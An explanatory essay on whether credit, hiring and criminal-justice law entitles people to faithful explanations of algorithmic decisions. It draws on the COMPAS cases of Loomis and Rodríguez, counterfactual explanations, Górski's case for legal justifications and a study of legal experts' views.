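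The biggest gap for borrowers is in the privacy law behind the regulations. It exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That covers most of what a consumer tells a lender when she applies for a loan, so our loan applicant would probably get nothing from the regulations, even though they list lending. They are more useful to the job applicant whom the software ranked 212th, because federal law gives her no general right to the reasons for her rejection. In California she could ask how the software arrived at her rank if no recruiter had properly reviewed her application.

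## Whether the law rules out models that cannot explain themselves

Neither European nor American credit law names a type of model that lenders may not use. Some types could still be illegal in practice, by the following argument:

1. The law entitles people to the reasons for certain decisions about them.
2. Those reasons must be faithful.
3. Some models cannot supply faithful reasons.
4. Organisations may therefore not use those models for those decisions.

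This works only if a lender can't use the excuse that its model is too complicated to explain. The CJEU has rejected it, and Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models.

But the law doesn't entitle everyone to reasons. As the lawyer Rebecca Wexler recounts in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the court sentenced him to six years in prison. He objected that the tool counted his sex against him, but its maker, Northpointe, wouldn't reveal how COMPAS used that information. The state's Supreme Court found no violation of his rights. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that Loomis knew which factors COMPAS considered and could verify his own answers, but objects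 that nobody outside the company can check whether COMPAS combines those factors sensibly.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that American law often doesn't require reasons. Couples can divorce without giving any, and a company that sells a badly designed product must compensate the people it injures, however it arrived at the design. In most discrimination cases, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. This rule is hard on an applicant refused by a model, because she may have no grounds for suspicion until she sees an explanation.

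When lenders must give reasons, the reasons have to be true. European law requires a lender to explain what it "actually applied", and American law requires it to accurately describe the factors it considered. The most doubtful step in the argument that the law rules out some models is the claim that those models can't meet this standard. No current method gives a complete account of a large neural network's decision, but a lender can find true counterfactuals by rerunning the network with different inputs. Whether these are enough depends on what the applicant needs them for.

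### What a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote distinguish between justifying a model, seeking recourse and contesting a decision, each of which requires different information. To justify using a model, a lender needs evidence of the model's track record. Experts can produce that evidence, and a refused applicant only needs assurance that they have done so. For recourse, she needs advice on what to change, and she can assume that the refusal was sound and the lender wants to help. If she contests the refusal, she and the lender are opponents. She has to find the mistake, and the lender may be better off if she doesn't. Huang and Grote expect her only to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not to prove that the decision was wrong.

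The CJEU ties the right to an explanation mainly to contesting a decision, so the information should at least help people find mistakes. Huang and Grote consider whether counterfactuals help people find three kinds of error.

In one discrimination case, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, had applied for low-skilled service jobs. The lawsuit alleged that the hiring software used personality tests to reject people with certain mental health conditions. Behm could have used the statement "With a better personality test score, you would have got an interview" as evidence of discrimination. He would also have had to show that his disorder had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. But an employer could truthfully have given him a different explanation, for instance that more work experience would have been enough to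 get an interview.

Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of the forbidden features. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, n features require 2ⁿ − 1 tests, so five features require 31.

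A model can also apply a generally sound pattern to someone it doesn't fit. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If he learns that the model would have given a different answer for a meat-eater, he can object that the pattern doesn't apply to him. To do this, he needs to receive that particular counterfactual and know a fair amount of medicine.

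The remaining kind is an error in the data or the arithmetic. Suppose Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses her because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she may notice that hers already is, but she won't if it tells her only about some other change that would have been enough. Huang and Grote think it is much easier to show her the data, ask her to confirm it, and rerun the application if anything is wrong.

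In all three examples, some true counterfactual would help, and the organisation could find it by rerunning even a very opaque model. But the organisation chooses which counterfactual to send. It also has an excuse for sending an unhelpful one, because the best counterfactuals for recourse concern things people can change, such as their debts, whereas discrimination is best proved with counterfactuals about things they can't change.

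Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people submit altered versions of their own applications to the model. The number of queries would have to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Case workers who know the model and the law would help people choose what to alter, since Behm might not have realised that his disorder had anything to do with the test. This would cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much would be reasonable.

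### One wrong answer on a parole form

Glenn Rodríguez had to improvise this kind of query in prison. He was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans for years, and had a job waiting for him. In July 2016, New York's parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

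Washington Monthly traces the score to question 19 on the assessment form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The evaluator ticked "yes" when he should have ticked "no". This was worse than a typing error, because the question calls for the evaluator's opinion and COMPAS receives the official disciplinary record separately.

Rodríguez knew the answer was wrong, but he couldn't tell whether it mattered, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. So he compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers were the same as his except on question 19. When staff reassessed another man and changed only that answer from "yes" to "no", that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

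In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer needed changing, but nobody corrected the score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same "high risk" rating, argued that it didn't represent him, and got parole.

Accounts of the case differ on how much he could show. Wexler's shorter article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), reports that he couldn't explain the error's effect, as does *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). But the details in Wexler's longer article suggest that he had good evidence of the effect, although it came from another man's score.

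Rodríguez checked the answers on his form and found a mistake, but he couldn't get anyone to correct it. Showing him the form was therefore not enough, which counts against the Wisconsin court's reasoning in Loomis's case. The prison could have settled the matter by rerunning the form with one answer changed, but this counterfactual would have helped only if it changed the answer to question 19.

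Rudin and colleagues conclude that the scoring itself has to be transparent. Another good reason for this is that a company's description of a secret model may be wrong. Northpointe's documentation describes the COMPAS scores for re-arrest as weighted sums in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. When Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores of defendants in Broward County, the lowest scores lay on a curve that fell more steeply at younger ages.

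However, Rodríguez's obstacle was secrecy, so his case doesn't show that prisons should avoid opaque models. He would have been better off with a neural network that he was allowed to query. Even with the coordinator's letter, he needed somebody with a duty to correct the score. New York's parole board was still using COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its lack of transparency in an op-ed described in Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

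### Justifications in place of explanations

What caused a decision may be the wrong question for applicants to ask. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the usual explanation methods grew out of developers' need to find faults in their models. A bank that passes the results on to its customers may formally satisfy the law without helping anyone, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". In one study he cites, lawyers looked at texts in which a tool had marked the passages that most influenced a model's output. The lawyers were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments, and didn't know how to interpret the markings.

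Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the grounds they can give for it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to her ruling, but she doesn't have to report what went on in her brain as she reached it. Even if she follows an expert's opinion, she can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should justify its decisions to its customers in the same way.

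A letter of this kind might read: "Your debts are 40% of your income. We lend only to people below 35%, because borrowers above that level often fall behind when interest rates rise." The applicant could dispute the figure, the policy or the reason for the policy. She couldn't get that reason from a scorecard trained on past loans, which contains only the points.

The letter could leave out what decided the case, such as her postcode, even if every sentence in it were true. She would check her debts, find the figure correct and give up. The lender might meanwhile approve someone with the same debts in a better postcode.

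The comparison with judges doesn't remove this worry. Judges may also have motives they don't mention, but *The Case Against Explainability* notes that a legal reason is usually a rule broader than the decision, and that giving it binds the decision-maker in later cases. A refusal letter doesn't bind the lender this way. If the lender really refused everyone with debts above 35%, the justification would also be a faithful explanation, and the lender could prove it by showing that its system applies the rule.

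Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, using the applicant's data and the output of explanation tools. He recognises that the models sometimes make things up, and wants to add logical rules written by experts. The rules might catch false statements about the applicant's debts, but they wouldn't catch a true statement about something that played no part in the decision. A language model can write a convincing letter for any refusal, so using one would make it easier to hide the real reason.

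Elsewhere in the paper, Górski takes the more moderate position that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, which is much easier to defend. He also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data in which the CJEU accepted that AI can make the reasoning behind a decision impossible to trace and so deprive people of an effective legal remedy. A justification written afterwards wouldn't solve that problem, because it concerns what produced the decision.

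### What legal experts thought of sample explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in law and AI to judge, under the GDPR, explanations of an imaginary bank's refusals. They contacted about thirty experts. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The bank's model was a large collection of decision trees trained on German credit data, and it was 81.5% accurate. The experts played the part of the bank's legal adviser. They considered two refused customers whom the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one by mistake. All the experts saw a chart, based on Shapley values, of how much each input mattered on average across all customers. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a chart of the customer's own Shapley values,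 a table of two counterfactuals, or a pair of rules, one giving the conditions behind the refusal and the other giving conditions that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Shapley values | 9 | No | No | No |
| The customer's Shapley values | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | No |
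| Two counterfactuals | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Pair of rules | 4 | Evenly split | Half no, half unsure | Opinions varied |

The experts preferred explanations of individual decisions to the general chart, but often had trouble understanding either. One interviewee complained that the pictures were unclear to "even me, who has read a paper or two". Several wanted plain text to go with the charts. Their answers were almost the same whether or not the model had been right about the customer.

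One expert thought the counterfactuals would please a customer, who could improve her finances and reapply, but said they did not help in assessing the risk of discrimination. This fits Huang and Grote's argument that information suitable for recourse is often useless for contesting a decision. In two interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification to the explanation, which supports Górski's moderate position.

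Nine experts are too few to represent legal opinion, and State and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The experts also judged charts and tables produced by existing software, with short descriptions, and a bank could write something clearer. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case, issued the month after the study appeared, may also give counterfactuals a better legal standing than the experts' doubts suggest. But hardly any of the experts thought an explanation alone could show that a refusal was lawful, and the Court's judgment doesn't contradict that.

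### People misreport their reasons too

A loan officer who turns down an applicant may not know her own reasons either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s showing that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards. In 2017 they recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation as people, at least for now. Huang and Grote discuss other critics, who object that a right to explanation would set a double standard by demanding more transparency from algorithms than anyone expects of public policy or service industries.

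American lenders already face the same legal standard whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision. In practice, the standard is easier to enforce when a network decides, because the lender can rerun the model in seconds with a different ZIP code, whereas a loan officer can't forget an application and judge it again. The fact that this test doesn't work on people doesn't make it unfair to use on models.

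The time it takes to explain a decision also matters. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. Rerunning a model takes people almost no time, so this is a weak argument against asking for counterfactuals. It is a stronger argument against asking for a full account of a network's calculation, which could take researchers hours or days per decision. No loan officer could give such an account of her own thinking either.

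Having to give reasons can also improve a person's decisions, even if the reasons she gives aren't quite accurate. According to *The Case Against Explainability*, people who know they will have to explain themselves tend to decide more slowly and carefully, and to choose something they can defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say the effect can be bad as well as good. A trained model doesn't become more careful because somebody will explain its output later, so a false explanation of that output has no value.

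### Human review, audits and the choice of model

*The Case Against Explainability* uses this difference to argue against giving explanations to the people affected. It finds that reason-giving in law serves four purposes: better decisions, a fair procedure, respect for people as autonomous agents, and greater authority for the decision-maker. It argues that explanations of a model's output mostly fail to serve the first three but serve the last very well. An applicant who gets a fluent letter may accept a bad decision more readily than one who gets no reasons.

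This is a serious risk if the law accepts any convincing letter. But a duty to give true reasons can influence which model and inputs people choose and which records the lender keeps. For example, a manager who expects to have to tell applicants that their postcode affected the decision might leave it out of the model.

Human review is the most obvious alternative. Rodríguez was released because people were willing to disregard his score. But he had spent months trying to get that score corrected, and other officials may be less willing to disagree with a computer. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which authorities relied on opaque risk-assessment tools that contributed to discrimination against families. A reviewer who sees only the same file and the same score has little reason to reach a different result unless the applicant can point to a specific error.

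Audits can find problems that no applicant could see from her own letter, such as a model refusing one ethnic group more often than another with similar finances. Some critics Huang and Grote describe would focus on a model's effects on society instead of individual explanations, or have independent institutions certify models as they do medicines. But a model can pass an audit with 95% accuracy and still be wrong about Yaojun, and the auditors wouldn't notice that Aisha's bank had miscalculated her debts.

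According to Huang and Grote, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right to an explanation on the grounds that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around the rules institutions apply to them and to challenge decisions. Her critics reply that this interest isn't enough to establish a right, or that laypeople couldn't make real use of the explanations. Vredenburgh also proposes that experts help people interpret the explanations, so the second objection is partly about the cost of providing that help. Huang and Grote point out that the alternatives also have a drawback, because they give the people affected no role.

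Lawmakers could also restrict which models organisations may use. Rudin and colleagues make a strong case for this in criminal justice, where simple models have matched COMPAS. The usual defence of secrecy is that companies won't invest in a product others can copy. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics have always been willing to work on such models, so the courts could have good ones for free.

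People still need to check the data that goes into a readable model. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander.

For loans, the argument at the beginning supports a narrower conclusion than a ban on opaque models. A lender may not use a model for a decision if it can't give the reasons that the law requires for that decision. Whether it can give them depends on the lender as well as the model. A large bank might run its own neural network, keep every application and test each refusal before it writes to the applicant. A small lender might rent a similar network from a supplier that updates it every week and deletes the old version. If an applicant asks in June why the small lender refused her in May, the lender can't rerun the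 model that made the decision. If it didn't work out the reasons at the time, it can't lawfully guess them later, so a scorecard would have been a better choice for this lender.
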